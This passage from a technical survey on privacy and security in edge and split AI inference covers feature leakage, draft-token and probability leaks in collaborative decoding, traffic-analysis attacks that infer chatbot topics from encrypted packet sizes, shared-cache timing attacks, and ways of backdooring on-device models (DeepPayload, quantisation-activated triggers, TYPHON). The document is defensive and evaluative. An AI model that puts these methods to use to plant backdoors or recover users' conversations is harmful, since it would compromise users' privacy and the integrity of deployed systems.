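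An attacker who knew about the defence could compare only the features that survived, or run each guessed prompt through PriPert and check whether the result matched. PriPert's figures are therefore good evidence that it stops attackers who don't know about it, but weak evidence that it stops those who do.

The zeros may also reveal something about the input. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026) examines systems that send only the largest features to save bandwidth. These systems send the features' values and their positions. For the features (0, 7, 0, 5), the values are 7 and 5 and the positions are 2 and 4. The positions can reveal what is in a picture, though engineers usually worry about the values. Each feature in a vision model responds to a particular pattern in a particular part of the picture, so sending its position reveals that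 the pattern is there.

The team split the features from ResNet-18 into the largest 5 per cent and the rest. To find out which part leaked, they trained a network to reconstruct pictures from each part separately and scored the reconstructions by structural similarity (SSIM).

| What the server receives | Server's accuracy | Similarity of reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 53.1% | 0.56 |
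| Largest 5%, values and positions | 52.2% | 0.44 |
| Positions only | 49.8% | 0.43 |
| Values in random positions | 16.2% | 0.15 |

Nearly all the leakage came from the positions. The positions alone were also almost enough for classification, so they are hard to hide. Randomising them protected the pictures but ruined the server's accuracy. Fixing them in advance removed this leak, but the values at those positions still leaked information.

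With photos of faces, an attacker using only the positions picked the right person out of 211 on the first guess 20.8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent by chance. None of those people were in the reconstruction network's training data. The positions took up about 0.29 bits per feature, while sending every feature in full took 16 bits, so a message more than 50 times smaller can still identify someone.

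Both attackers in this study knew how the device chose which features to send. On the face photos, a search like ActInv's reached a similarity of only 0.08 from the positions, while the trained network reached 0.75. A developer who tested only the search would have concluded that the positions were safe. On the general photos, a network trained on just 100 pictures did better than the search. This result concerns pictures, and whether the positions of PriPert's zeros reveal prompts in the same way has yet to be tested.

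### Shuffling the pieces of a picture

A vision transformer, a common kind of image model, cuts a picture into patches and turns each patch into a token. It then adds a positional embedding to each token, a list of numbers that marks where the patch belongs. A device can then shuffle the tokens without changing the server's answer, because each token still carries its position.

An attacker can read them too. Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026), in *Position Matters*, found that shuffling reduced the average similarity of a standard attack's reconstructions from 0.70 to 0.25. That looks like strong protection, but the standard attack fails only because it expects the tokens in order. Their own attack, SARA, does what someone would do with a jigsaw whose pieces have grid references on the back:

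1. A small network, trained on other pictures, predicts each token's original place among the 196 patches.
2. The attacker puts the tokens back in order, and another network fills any gaps from the surrounding patches.
3. An ordinary reconstruction network turns the result into a picture.

Against shuffling alone, SARA's pictures were about as good as those from unshuffled tokens, even when the device ran many of the model's layers.

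Removing tokens works better, because the device no longer sends the removed ones to the server. The team tried dropping tokens at random and merging similar ones, and chose the settings that best balanced accuracy against reconstruction. For ViT-B/16, a model trained to classify pictures, this substantially reduced the quality of SARA's reconstructions only when the device ran most of the layers. For MAE-B/16, which was trained to fill in missing patches, the similarity stayed above 0.5 at every split, apparently because that training leaves plenty of information in the remaining tokens that an attacker can use to fill in the missing ones.

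### Training the device's layers to leave things out

Deleting features after the model has produced them is a crude way to remove private information. A developer can instead train the device's layers to keep what the task needs and discard the rest, an idea known as the information bottleneck. Liu and colleagues describe a version that adds an explicit limit on private information. Let *X* be the photo, *Z* the features sent, *U* the useful fact the server needs and *S* the sensitive fact to hide. Training then tries to

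minimise I(*X*; *Z*), subject to I(*U*; *Z*) ≥ *R*ᵤ and I(*S*; *Z*) ≤ *R*ₛ.

*I* is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. *R*ᵤ is the minimum amount of useful information the developer will accept, and *R*ₛ is the maximum leakage. Perfectly identifying which of 40 equally common objects is in a photo takes only log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, so in principle the device could withhold everything else.

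The same aim can be stated as maximising the conditional entropy H(*X*|*Z*), which is how uncertain an attacker remains about the photo, in bits, after seeing the features. It equals H(*X*) − I(*X*; *Z*). Since H(*X*), the uncertainty before transmission, is fixed, maximising H(*X*|*Z*) is the same as minimising I(*X*; *Z*), the information the features reveal. Hoefler and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Xia and others that trains split models this way.

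This is hard to do in practice. Nobody can calculate the mutual information between real photos and their features exactly, so developers estimate it or train the device's layers against a simulated attacker. Features that defeat the simulated attacker may still reveal information to a stronger one. A network trained to hide one sensitive fact, such as a person's identity, may still reveal another, such as their age. Sometimes the sensitive fact is the one the server has to learn, such as whether a patient has skin cancer.

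Leggio and colleagues tested a defence of this kind properly, by retraining SARA against it. In their defence, the device shuffled its tokens. They removed the positional embeddings from the device's layers, then retrained those layers one block at a time until the whole model's outputs resembled the original's. The server's layers stayed the same, so one server could still work with many kinds of device. A stronger version also trained the device's layers against a network trained to predict each token's position.

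| Model and blocks on the device | Similarity, basic defence | Similarity, stronger defence | Accuracy, basic defence | Accuracy, stronger defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, 2 blocks | 0.37 | 0.29 | 78.3% | 71.9% |
| ViT-B/16, 8 blocks | 0.36 | 0.21 | 81.3% | 68.4% |
| MAE-B/16, 2 blocks | 0.38 | 0.36 | 62.6% | 63.7% |
| MAE-B/16, 8 blocks | 0.50 | 0.38 | 72.0% | 71.0% |

The basic defence made the reconstructions much worse with little loss of accuracy, which makes it one of the more promising results against a server. The stronger version reduced ViT-B/16's accuracy by 6 to 13 percentage points. But SARA still starts by putting the tokens in order, and an attacker might do better with a method that doesn't need the order, such as an image generator that works from the tokens' content. The test also used general photos and measured visual similarity, so it does not show whether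 someone could still be identified from a blurred face.

### Keeping an eavesdropper behind the server

An eavesdropper receives a different signal than the server does. Physical-layer security uses that difference to keep a message secret without a key. Liu and colleagues trace the idea to the wiretap channel, information theorist Aaron Wyner's model of a sender whose connections to a receiver and an eavesdropper differ in quality.

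The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the power of the received signal divided by the power of the noise. On a simple channel with Gaussian noise, a receiver can get at most log₂(1 + SNR) bits from each transmitted symbol. The secrecy rate is the server's limit minus the eavesdropper's:

log₂(1 + SNR of server) − log₂(1 + SNR of eavesdropper).

If the server's ratio is 15 and the eavesdropper's is 3, this gives log₂ 16 − log₂ 4 = 4 − 2 = 2 secret bits per symbol. Roughly, the sender fills each symbol with two message bits and two random bits. The server can decode all four, but the random bits use up the eavesdropper's capacity, so with suitable coding over a long message, the eavesdropper learns almost nothing about the message bits.

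If the eavesdropper walks closer and its ratio rises to 15, the secrecy rate falls to zero. Liu and colleagues cite work showing that when signals fade and recover, secret communication is possible even if the eavesdropper's channel is better on average, provided the sender adapts its power and speed as conditions change. But the sender doesn't know where a silent eavesdropper is or how good its antenna is, so it has to guess the eavesdropper's ratio. Encryption with a secret key doesn't require that guess. For features sent as bits, physical-layer methods are therefore best used as extra protection on top of encryption.

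**Beamforming and artificial noise.** A sender with several antennas can widen the gap between the server's reception and the eavesdropper's. In beamforming, it adjusts the timing and strength of each antenna's signal so that the waves reinforce one another more strongly at the server than elsewhere. It can also send artificial noise that cancels out at the server. Suppose the server receives two antennas equally well, while an eavesdropper receives the first at full strength and the second at half. The sender adds a random number *w* to the first antenna's signal and −*w* to the second's. The server receives *w* − *w* = 0, and the eavesdropper receives *w* − *w*/2 = *w*/2. If this noise reduces the eavesdropper's signal-to-noise ratio from 3 to 1, the secrecy rate in the earlier example rises from 2 to 3 bits, provided the sender has enough spare power to send the noise.

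According to Liu and colleagues, combining the two methods is nearly optimal for a strong signal sent to a receiver with one antenna, but can be far from optimal when the receiver has several. Seif and colleagues (2025) calculated that an eavesdropper would learn nothing about the features as the number of antennas on the sending device grew without limit. They assumed that the eavesdropper's channel is unrelated to the server's. But a phone has room for only a few antennas, and an eavesdropper standing next to the server may receive much the same signal.

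Like link encryption, these methods hide nothing from the server. It receives the features unaltered, so the answer need not be less accurate.

### When the signal is not made of bits

Physical-layer methods matter most for analogue transmission, the 6G approach that puts features directly onto the radio waveform. If a device sends a feature of 0.50 and it arrives as 0.52, the model will probably give the same answer. Ordinary encryption does not tolerate such errors, because a standard cipher works on exact bits, and a slightly wrong encrypted block decrypts to something unrelated. Without encryption, even an eavesdropper's poor copy of the signal resembles the features.

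Liu and colleagues describe a compromise called DeepJSCEC. A neural network still turns the input into a signal, but the device rounds that signal to a fixed set of values, as a digital radio would, and encrypts the result before transmission. The scheme's security depends on a mathematical problem that no known method can solve efficiently, not on the eavesdropper's location. Other designs train the transmitter to put private details into the parts of the signal that the eavesdropper receives poorly, which again requires assumptions about the eavesdropper's channel and about which details are private.

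Over-the-air computation is even harder to encrypt. In this method, 12 cameras transmit at once and the server receives the sum of their features. If two sensors send 5 and 3, the server receives only the total, 8. If each sensor first encrypted its number with an ordinary cipher, the radio waves would add the encrypted values, and the result would not decrypt to 8. Some encryption schemes preserve addition, but they work on exact numbers, which the noise of an analogue channel would corrupt.

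Nordlund, Maßny and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Over-the-Air Computation Against Multiple Eavesdroppers using Correlated Artificial Noise*, studied how much such a system leaks. The sensors adjust their signals so that the waves line up at the server. The waves usually don't line up at an eavesdropper, so one signal may partly cancel another. In the example, an eavesdropper might receive 5 − 3 = 2, which reveals little about the sum.

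That accidental protection is strong against one eavesdropper and largely disappears when several cooperate. Suppose a second one, standing elsewhere, hears the first sensor at full strength and the second at half, and receives 5 + 1.5 = 6.5. If the two know how the signals reached them, they can solve

*a* − *b* = 2
*a* + *b*/2 = 6.5

and find that *a* = 5 and *b* = 3. If they know nothing about the phase of the signals, meaning how the waves line up, the calculation by Nordlund and colleagues shows that they cannot estimate the sum any better than by always guessing its average.

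Information can leak even when an eavesdropper's average error is high. The team gives the example of an eavesdropper who learns the size of a number but not its sign. If the size is 3, the number is equally likely to be 3 or −3, so the guess with the smallest average error is still 0, as before. But the eavesdropper has ruled out every other number. A high average error is therefore a weaker guarantee than either perfect secrecy or differential privacy.

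The proposed defence is for the sensors to add coordinated artificial noise. In the example, one sensor adds 4 and the other subtracts 4, so they send 9 and −1. The server still receives 8, while the first eavesdropper receives 10 instead of 2. In simulations, coordinated noise protected the sum almost as well as independent noise, which would have made the server's result less accurate. The analysis assumed strong eavesdroppers that knew their own channels exactly and combined their recordings optimally.

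The noise cancels only if the sensors agree on it in advance and know their channels to the server well. The method also becomes weaker as the number of eavesdroppers approaches the number of sensors. Two eavesdroppers with good receivers could solve for 9 and −1, and if they also knew how the signals combine at the server, they could add them to get 8, just as the server does.

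## What do draft tokens, packet sizes and response times reveal?

Draft tokens can reveal private text to a server even when that text never appears in the answer. The sizes and timing of encrypted packets often reveal the topic of a conversation, and sometimes much of its wording, to someone who cannot decrypt them. Response times can show one user of a shared server what another has asked.

### How a rejected draft leaks

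Each round of speculative decoding between a device's small model and a server's large one works as follows:

1. The device drafts a few tokens and records the probability *q* that its model gave each one.
2. It sends the draft to the server.
3. The server's model calculates its own probability *p* for every drafted token in a single pass.
4. The server goes through the draft from left to right. It accepts a token with probability *p*/*q*, or always if *p* is at least as large as *q*.
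5. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens to which its own model gives more probability than the device's model did.

Suppose an answer can begin only with "Yes" or "It". The device's model gives "Yes" a probability of 80 per cent and "It" 20 per cent, and the server's model does the reverse. The device drafts "Yes" 80 per cent of the time and the server accepts a quarter of those drafts, so 20 per cent of answers begin with "Yes", the same share the server would have produced alone. The device's model therefore changes the speed of the answers but not their probabilities.

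Drafts reveal little if the server already has the whole prompt, as in the version that Wu and colleagues measured. Some newer designs keep a private document on the device and send the server only the question, but the drafts come from a model that has read the document. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether they can make a $5,000 transfer. The device, which has the bank statement, sends the draft "Yes, your balance of $12,480 covers it". The server, which has only the question, rejects this draft and writes that it depends on the balance. The user sees a harmless answer, but the server's operator now has the balance, and nobody could discover the leak by checking answers.

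To measure the leak, Yuan and colleagues planted a random six-digit code in each of 96 documents. The user asked for the code in 48 sessions and about something else in the other 48. The server never put the code in an answer, but in 5 of the sessions about the code, all six digits reached the server in rejected drafts. This happened in none of the other sessions, which suggests that drafts mainly leak whatever the user is asking about. The true rate is probably higher, because the team counted only complete codes. Each draft was five tokens long, and the Qwen models they tested use one token per digit, so no single draft could hold a whole code.

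### Probabilities and chosen tokens

Other designs average the two models' predictions for every token. *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gave the device's model a weight of 0.7 and the server's 0.3. If the device's model gives "opioid" a probability of 0.6 and the server's gives it 0.1, the weighted average is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45.

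Either the device or the server can average the two sets of probabilities. If the server does it, the device must upload its probabilities, including those of many words that never appear in the answer. If the device does it, the server sends its probabilities and receives only the chosen token.

The team tested both versions on 1,000 medical questions, each with a private passage on the device. They marked the phrases needed for the answer, such as "respiratory depression", and measured the share of those phrases' tokens that appeared among the 100 most likely candidates at any step. The share was 56.6 per cent when the device uploaded probabilities. It was still 43.0 per cent when the device sent only the chosen tokens and the server had only its own model's candidates, which it recalculated after each token it received.

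The second figure overstates the leak. An answer could be up to 256 tokens long, so the lists could hold thousands of different words, and a model answering a medical question would list some of the correct words without any information from the device. The same applies to the team's reconstructions of the private passages, which contained 41.1 per cent of the original words with uploaded probabilities and 39.2 per cent with chosen tokens.

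The team's defence, CoVeil, makes the device check two things before uploading a probability. These are how much the probability would help select the best token and how far it differs from the server's own, since a large difference probably comes from the private passage. CoVeil reduced the exposed share by 75.7 per cent on the medical questions and 87.2 per cent on everyday ones, while accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. The device can often upload nothing, because the server would have chosen the same token anyway.

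CoVeil did little to hide what the chosen tokens reveal, reducing the medical figure only from 43.0 to 40.4 per cent. The device has to send a token at every step, and avoiding the revealing ones soon makes the answer worse. CoVeil also has no mathematical guarantee, and it was not tested against attacks that infer information from which probabilities the device withheld.

### Sending only the answer

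ADLER, a protocol proposed by Yuan and colleagues, comes with a guarantee. The server drafts up to eight tokens ahead and sends them with the probabilities of the 64 most likely tokens at each position. The device combines these probabilities with its own model's predictions to choose each token. It sends nothing while its choices match the server's. When a choice differs, or after eight tokens, it sends the answer so far and the server continues from there.

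Every message from the device is therefore the beginning of the answer. The team proved that the content of these messages reveals no more than the answer does, even to a malicious server. No version of ADLER leaked the planted code in any other way. The proof does not cover timing, which could still depend on the private document.

The server still reads the answer. When users asked for the code, the unrestricted version included it in 96 per cent of answers. ADLER can limit this with a budget measured in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. For each token, the device deducts an amount based on how far the private document has shifted the probabilities away from the server's, and it stops using the document when the budget runs out. A random six-digit code contains 13.8 nats. A budget of 4 nats limits the server's chance of guessing it to 34 per cent, which is poor protection.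 Reducing the chance to 0.1 per cent would require a budget of 0.006 nats, and the document could then hardly affect the answer.

A tight budget greatly reduced accuracy in tests on school mathematics problems with every number hidden from the server. A small model on the device solved 41 per cent alone. With ADLER and no budget it solved 83 per cent, using an average of 72 nats, compared with 92 per cent when everything was uploaded. With a budget of 16 nats it solved 2 per cent, the same as the server working without the numbers. Alternatively, the server can write a program with placeholders, which the device then runs with the real numbers. This solved 69 per cent and disclosed nothing beyond the masked problem, so it is a better choice for someone who wants secrecy.

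The team designed ADLER for a distant cloud. They calculated that, with a 100-millisecond round trip, ADLER would spend 5.4 seconds per mathematics answer on communication, compared with 29.6 seconds for sending every token separately. If an edge server's round trip took 10 milliseconds, ADLER would need less than one second and the simpler method about three. Sending every token separately might then be fast enough, and like ADLER, it sends the server only the answer.

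### What packet sizes give away

An eavesdropper without the keys cannot read drafts, probabilities or answers protected by TLS, but can see how long each message is. As McDonald and Bar Or (2025) explain in *Whisper Leak*, modern encryption adds only a constant *C* to a message's length:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + *C*.

Chat services usually stream the answer as the model produces it, often with one token per message. Suppose *C* is 100 bytes and the eavesdropper records packets of 105, 108 and 103 bytes. In plain English text one character takes one byte, so the tokens have 5, 8 and 3 characters. "Avoid alcohol if" and "Plant flowers in" both fit, counting the space before each later word as part of its token. A longer run of lengths rules out far more sentences, and a classifier can learn which length patterns are typical of a topic without working out any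 words.

McDonald and Bar Or tried this on 28 commercial models. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and asked each version 100 times. For comparison, they asked up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages, trained detectors on 80 of the 100 versions and tested them on the other 20.

They scored each detector by the area under its precision-recall curve. A perfect detector scores 100 per cent, and guessing would score about 50 per cent on their data. The best detector scored above 98 per cent for 12 models. (They report 17 in the text, but their full results list only 12, plus one at exactly 98.0.) The lowest score was 71.2 per cent, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

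Conversations about money laundering would be far rarer in real traffic, so the researchers projected their results to 10,000 unrelated conversations for each relevant one. They report that for 17 models every alarm would be correct if the detector only had to catch 5 to 20 per cent of the relevant conversations.

The test was too small to establish that. For several models, the projected share of correct alarms drops from 100 to 10.5 per cent when the detector has to catch half the relevant conversations. A single false alarm among the roughly 2,340 unrelated test conversations would produce this drop. A detector that wrongly flags one conversation in 2,000 would raise no false alarms in nearly a third of tests that size. In the projected mix, it would raise 25 false alarms for every correct one, so only about 4 per cent of its alarms would be right. Such alarms could still help a government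 decide whom to watch more closely, but they would be weak evidence against any one person.

### Recovering the conversation

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NETECHO*, a different team from the one behind CoVeil, tried to recover the text itself. Their attacker uses the same app as the victim and collects thousands of conversations with their packet patterns. The attacker then proceeds as follows:

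1. Find the collected conversations whose patterns most resemble the victim's.
2. Have a language model write a similar answer, allowing only tokens whose lengths fit the recorded packets.
3. Have another model guess the prompt that led to the answer.
4. Submit the guesses to the app, keep those whose packets match best, and repeat.

A recovery counted as successful if it was at least 50 per cent similar to the original, and the reported success rate averaged 95 per cent over 1,200 conversations. That threshold is low for such repetitive data. In the medical set, prompts from the attacker's collection already scored 0.85 out of 1 for word overlap with the victim's prompt, and on DeepSeek's web chat the attack raised this only to 0.88. The legal answers are better evidence that packet lengths reveal text. The attack raised their character-level similarity from 0.42 to 0.90, so the packet lengths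 must have supplied much of the wording.

The attack also identified which of ten medical topics a DeepSeek web chat was about, with 98 per cent accuracy. Each packet in these chats had a fixed overhead of 102 bytes. But the classifier had to pick one of the ten topics, so the test did not measure the false-alarm rate for conversations about anything else.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested the models closest to what an edge server might run. The team ran ten open models with roughly 3 to 15 billion weights on its own server and recorded 60,000 conversations. Using only the response packets, a classifier correctly sorted unfamiliar prompts into six kinds of task, such as summarising or writing code, 67.4 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 16.7 per cent of the time. The abstract reports 76.7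 per cent, but the detailed results do not support that figure. This test too used a fixed list of categories and gave no false-alarm rate, and it did not include a radio link, which might have disturbed the timing.

### Padding, batching and delays

A server can add random padding to each token, send tokens in batches or mix in fake packets. McDonald and Bar Or tested each measure on GPT-4o-mini, one of the models that leaked most.

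| Protection | Detector's score without it | Detector's score with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Somewhat more data |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in chunks |
| Fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

GPT-4o-mini benefited unusually little from batching, but batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. The researchers judged that an attack on padded traffic was probably no longer practical with current methods. This is plausible because false alarms quickly outnumber correct detections when a detector becomes slightly weaker. OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft introduced protections between August and October 2025, after the researchers had collected their data.

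Padding hides the length of a token but not how many tokens arrive together. In the NetEcho tests, padding cut the attack's accuracy on medical topics from 73 per cent to about 11, roughly the level of guessing, for GPT-4o's programming interface, but only from 94 to about 73 per cent for DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's model can produce several tokens at once, and the number depends on how predictable the text is. Speculative decoding has the same weakness, because the server accepts more drafted tokens when the text is easy to predict. In a test with drafts of up to six tokens, an attacker could identify the medical topic from the counts alone 78 per cent of the time. An edge system that uses speculative decoding should therefore pad its tokens and send the same number in every message.

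None of the three traffic studies measured the effect of adding random delays, which would probably help little on their own because packet sizes carry most of the information. For Mistral Large, McDonald and Bar Or's best detector scored 100 per cent using only sizes and 64 per cent using only timing. Reordering a few packets doesn't help much either. When Zhang and colleagues moved 7 per cent of the packets to random positions, their classifier still identified the topic at least 86 per cent of the time.

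The strongest protection is to send messages of equal size at equal intervals, with filler when no text is ready. An eavesdropper then learns little except how long the answer took. On an edge server, the added delay can be small. In Wu and colleagues' test, each token took 41 milliseconds, so batches of five would arrive about five times a second, and most readers would hardly notice the delay.

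### What changes at an edge server

An edge server that streams one token per TLS message leaks token lengths through packet sizes, just as a cloud server would. But fewer people can record those lengths if the server is next to the base station, because the answer never crosses the wider internet. Only the network operator, anyone who controls a Wi-Fi network the phone is using, and radio listeners can then do so.

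When an edge server passes difficult questions to a cloud model, it exposes traffic to the other observers again and may undo the cloud's protection. Zhang and colleagues found that chat apps built on a protected cloud service often forward the answer token by token through ordinary web software, without batching or padding. On such an app using GPT-4o, the classifier identified medical topics 92 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent on OpenAI's own interface. An edge server that relays answers therefore needs to add its own padding.

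Split inference also leaks information through message size. In Wu and colleagues' test, the device sent about 11.5 KB of features per token, so anyone who sees the size of the encrypted message can estimate the prompt's length, even without the keys needed to attempt feature inversion.

### Listening to the radio

A passive radio listener on 5G sees much less than someone who captures packets inside the network. *How Feasible are Passive Network Attacks on 5G Networks and Beyond?* (Mansour Bahar, Alayón Glazunov and Duvignau, first posted in 2025 and later updated) reviews 44 studies, mostly of attacks that only listen. Many of these attacks need to isolate a flow, the sequence of packets belonging to one connection. A Wi-Fi owner or network operator can usually separate flows by reading packet addresses. Air-interface encryption hides those addresses from a radio listener, and the base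 station may combine data from several apps into one radio transmission. For example, packets of 105, 108 and 103 bytes could go out together as one block of more than 316 bytes.

The listener can still read the unencrypted scheduling messages in which the base station assigns radio capacity to each phone under a temporary identifier. From these, the listener can tell roughly how much data a phone receives and when. Two research tools, NR-Scope and 5GSniffer, decode these messages on live 5G networks, but both needed extensive calibration.

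Equipment and position also limit what a listener can capture. A 5G channel can be 100 MHz wide, while cheap software radios capture about 20 MHz, which is enough only for some control signals. With beamforming, the listener also has to be within the beam or pick up a reflection or stray signal.

Monitoring the phone's transmissions instead avoids some of these problems. An attack called Crosshair measures when a phone is transmitting, without decoding anything. In more than 90 per cent of cases, it identified which of 78 apps was in use. Another study used unencrypted control messages to locate users to within 20 metres with 96 per cent accuracy. Mansour Bahar and colleagues conclude that 5G makes passive attacks considerably harder but that the evidence does not rule them out.

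None of the 44 studies targeted the answers of language models. The radio link might preserve the timing of tokens better than their size. A 5G time slot lasts a millisecond or less, so tokens produced 41 milliseconds apart would probably go out in separate transmissions, but the base station's block sizes would obscure their lengths. Since timing alone gave much weaker results in Whisper Leak, a radio listener would probably find it easier to learn that someone is using a chatbot than to learn what they are asking.

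### Timing a shared cache

Another user of the same server can learn about a prompt from response times, without seeing any of its packets. Many servers reuse an earlier prompt's key-value cache when a later prompt begins with the same tokens, even if the two prompts come from different users. The later user then gets the first token of the answer sooner.

Suppose a clinic's app sends a form with the diagnosis near the top, followed by 150 tokens of standard wording. An attacker with access to the same server submits the form with "lupus" filled in and times the response. If someone has recently sent the same form, the server can reuse its earlier processing of the whole form. If not, it must process everything from the diagnosis onwards. In Wu and colleagues' test, the server needed about 66 milliseconds for a 200-token prompt, or a third of a millisecond per token, so the response to a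 correct guess would arrive roughly 50 milliseconds sooner. The attacker can then try other diagnoses, but each guess works only once because submitting it puts that version of the form in the cache.

McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier research in which an attacker sharing a server used timing of this kind to infer other users' prompts. It also covered semantic caches, which reuse stored results for questions with a similar meaning, so the attacker does not have to guess the exact words. The attack is hardest when prompts are long and unpredictable from the start, because the attacker has to match all the text before the secret. Timing differences may be easier to measure from a nearby edge server, because its responses cross fewer networks that add delays.

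Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Privacy*, attribute side-channel leaks to the system around a language model, not to the model alone. An operator can therefore stop this leak without retraining the model by giving each user a separate cache. Separate caches require repeated computation and more memory. Llama-3.1-8B stores about 131 KB per token at 16 bits per number, so 1,000 tokens of shared instructions take up 131 MB. Separate copies for 20 users would need 2.6 GB, and at the speed in Wu and colleagues' test, each user's first request would take about a third of a second longer.

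The server can avoid most of that loss by sharing the cache only for instructions that are identical for everyone and keeping separate caches for everything after them, including users' text. It could also delay answers that use the shared cache until they take as long as the others, which would save computation but not make responses faster.

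## How can an attacker change what the model answers?

An attacker can change a model's answer by altering the input, the app that prepares it, the stored weights, the memory that holds them or the radio signal. Researchers have demonstrated the app and memory attacks on real software and hardware, while the evidence for radio attacks comes mostly from simulations of 6G designs. On an authenticated digital link, an outsider can do little more than interrupt the service, but a dishonest server or helper device can still return a false answer.

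### Small changes to the input

An adversarial perturbation works because a model adds up many small contributions. Suppose a simple road-sign detector multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and answers "stop sign" if the total is above zero. A photo scores 0.5. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, and brightens every other pixel by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0001, but 10,000 of them lower it by 1, to −0.5. The detector no longer answers "stop sign", although a person would hardly notice the difference.

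In general, the attacker looks for a change δ to the input *x* such that

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *f*(*x*),

where *f* gives the model's answer and ε is the largest change the attacker is willing to make. Someone who has copied the model can use its gradient to find δ efficiently. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe several attacks that need less:

- Smart App Attack identifies the public model that a developer started from and builds a similar one to practise on. It fooled 38 of 53 Android apps.
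- Another attack runs the app's own code to collect inputs and answers, then trains an imitation. Perturbations made on the imitation fooled ten real apps 66.6 per cent of the time on average.
- GenDroid only submits queries and refines its inputs according to the answers. It fooled Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps, 99 per cent of the time with an average of 77 queries.

All of these attackers must control the model's input, as a fraudster does during an identity check or a person does by putting a sticker on a road sign.

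The main defence is adversarial training. For each training example, the developer searches for the most damaging small change and trains the model to answer correctly in spite of it:

minimise over θ the average of [ max ℓ(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ],

where θ stands for the weights, *y* is the right answer and ℓ measures the error. The search makes training expensive. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, used 100 steps and three restarts, or about 300 extra passes through the model for each example. The finished model runs as fast as before, which suits small devices, but the training protects only against changes of roughly the kind and size that the developer tried.

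Six of the 17 attack papers in the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues concern adversarial inputs, but none of the 44 defence papers do. (That makes 61 papers, although the review's introduction says 71.) The review's scope partly explains this gap, because it covers only papers about running models on end-user devices, and adversarial training takes place before the model reaches the device. The review also describes one defence, FakeNN, as protecting against both theft and adversarial attacks, but its tables count FakeNN only under theft. Still, the review shows that few researchers have studied how to stop these attacks within the limits of a phone or sensor.

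### Tampering with the app

An attacker can change the code that prepares a photo for the model, without altering the photo or the model itself. This code normally resizes the photo, rotates it and rescales its colours. If an attacker makes it swap the red and blue values, the model receives a blue stop sign instead of a red one. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack of this type that succeeded on 81.56 per cent of 320 apps built with ML Kit, Google's machine-learning toolkit. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model but has to repackage the app and persuade someone to install the altered version.

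A backdoor makes a model behave normally until a chosen trigger appears in the input. DeepPayload, a 2021 attack, showed that someone could add a backdoor to a finished phone model without retraining it or having its training data. The attacker takes the model file apart, adds a small network that detects the trigger, and puts the file back together. If the detector outputs *t* = 1 when the trigger is present and *t* = 0 otherwise, the altered model in simplified form computes

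answer = *t* · (attacker's answer) + (1 − *t*) · (original answer).

The detector recognised its trigger up to 93.5 per cent of the time, and the attack worked on 54 of 116 real Android apps. These figures don't measure how many people would install altered copies of the apps.

Anyone who compares DeepPayload's model with the original can see the extra branch, so later attackers tried to hide the change. Huang and colleagues describe a backdoor that appears only after quantisation. Suppose a trigger switches on four features, each with a value of 10, and their weights are 0.6, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2. At full precision they contribute 6 − 2 − 2 − 2 = 0. Rounding the weights to whole numbers gives 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the contribution becomes 10. A developer who tests the model only before quantising it would miss the backdoor. Another attack, BARWM, keeps the model's structure unchanged and adds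 a slightly different, invisible trigger to each picture.

TYPHON, which Huang and colleagues call the first practical attack of its type on phone models, changes only the weights. It rebuilds the read-only model in an editable form, calculates harmful values for selected weights without any training, and writes them back. The altered model can perform badly in general or only when it receives a trigger. Finding the few weights that matter among millions is hard because phone models do not supply gradients and the attacker must preserve the model's ordinary answers.

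**Signed models.** A digital signature stops most of this tampering. The developer calculates a hash of the model file and signs it with a private key. Before loading the model, the device recalculates the hash and checks it against the signature. Altering a single weight changes the hash, so the device would reject a model modified by DeepPayload or TYPHON. The signature also has to cover the app's code, or an attacker could still change the preprocessing.

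An attacker who repackages an app can delete a check the app performs on itself, so the check belongs in software the attacker cannot replace. Secure boot provides such software by having each piece of start-up code verify the next before running it. According to an earlier survey summarised by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, secure boot and write-protected memory are light enough even for microcontrollers, the tiny processors in sensors and appliances.

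A signature proves who released a model, but not that the model is safe. If a developer builds on a public model that contains a backdoor, the developer's signature will cover the backdoor too. Developers should therefore test the quantised version they ship, although testing may still miss a trigger that nobody thinks to try.

### Flipping a bit in memory

A fault that flips one bit of the model's weights in memory can change an answer while leaving the stored file intact. A signature check at loading time does not protect against faults that occur after the weights are loaded.

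A computer stores an 8-bit weight of 3 as 00000011. In the usual format for signed whole numbers, the top bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Flipping the top bit gives 10000011, which is −128 + 2 + 1 = −125.

*Securing LLMs in the Wild* argues that quantised models are especially fragile for this reason. It contrasts a flip in a 4-bit weight, which can change the value by half or reverse its sign, with a flip in the mantissa of a 32-bit floating-point weight, which has a negligible effect. But a floating-point number also has an exponent. A 16-bit weight consists of a sign bit, five exponent bits *e* and ten mantissa bits *m*, and its ordinary values are

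±2^(*e* − 15) · (1 + *m*/1024).

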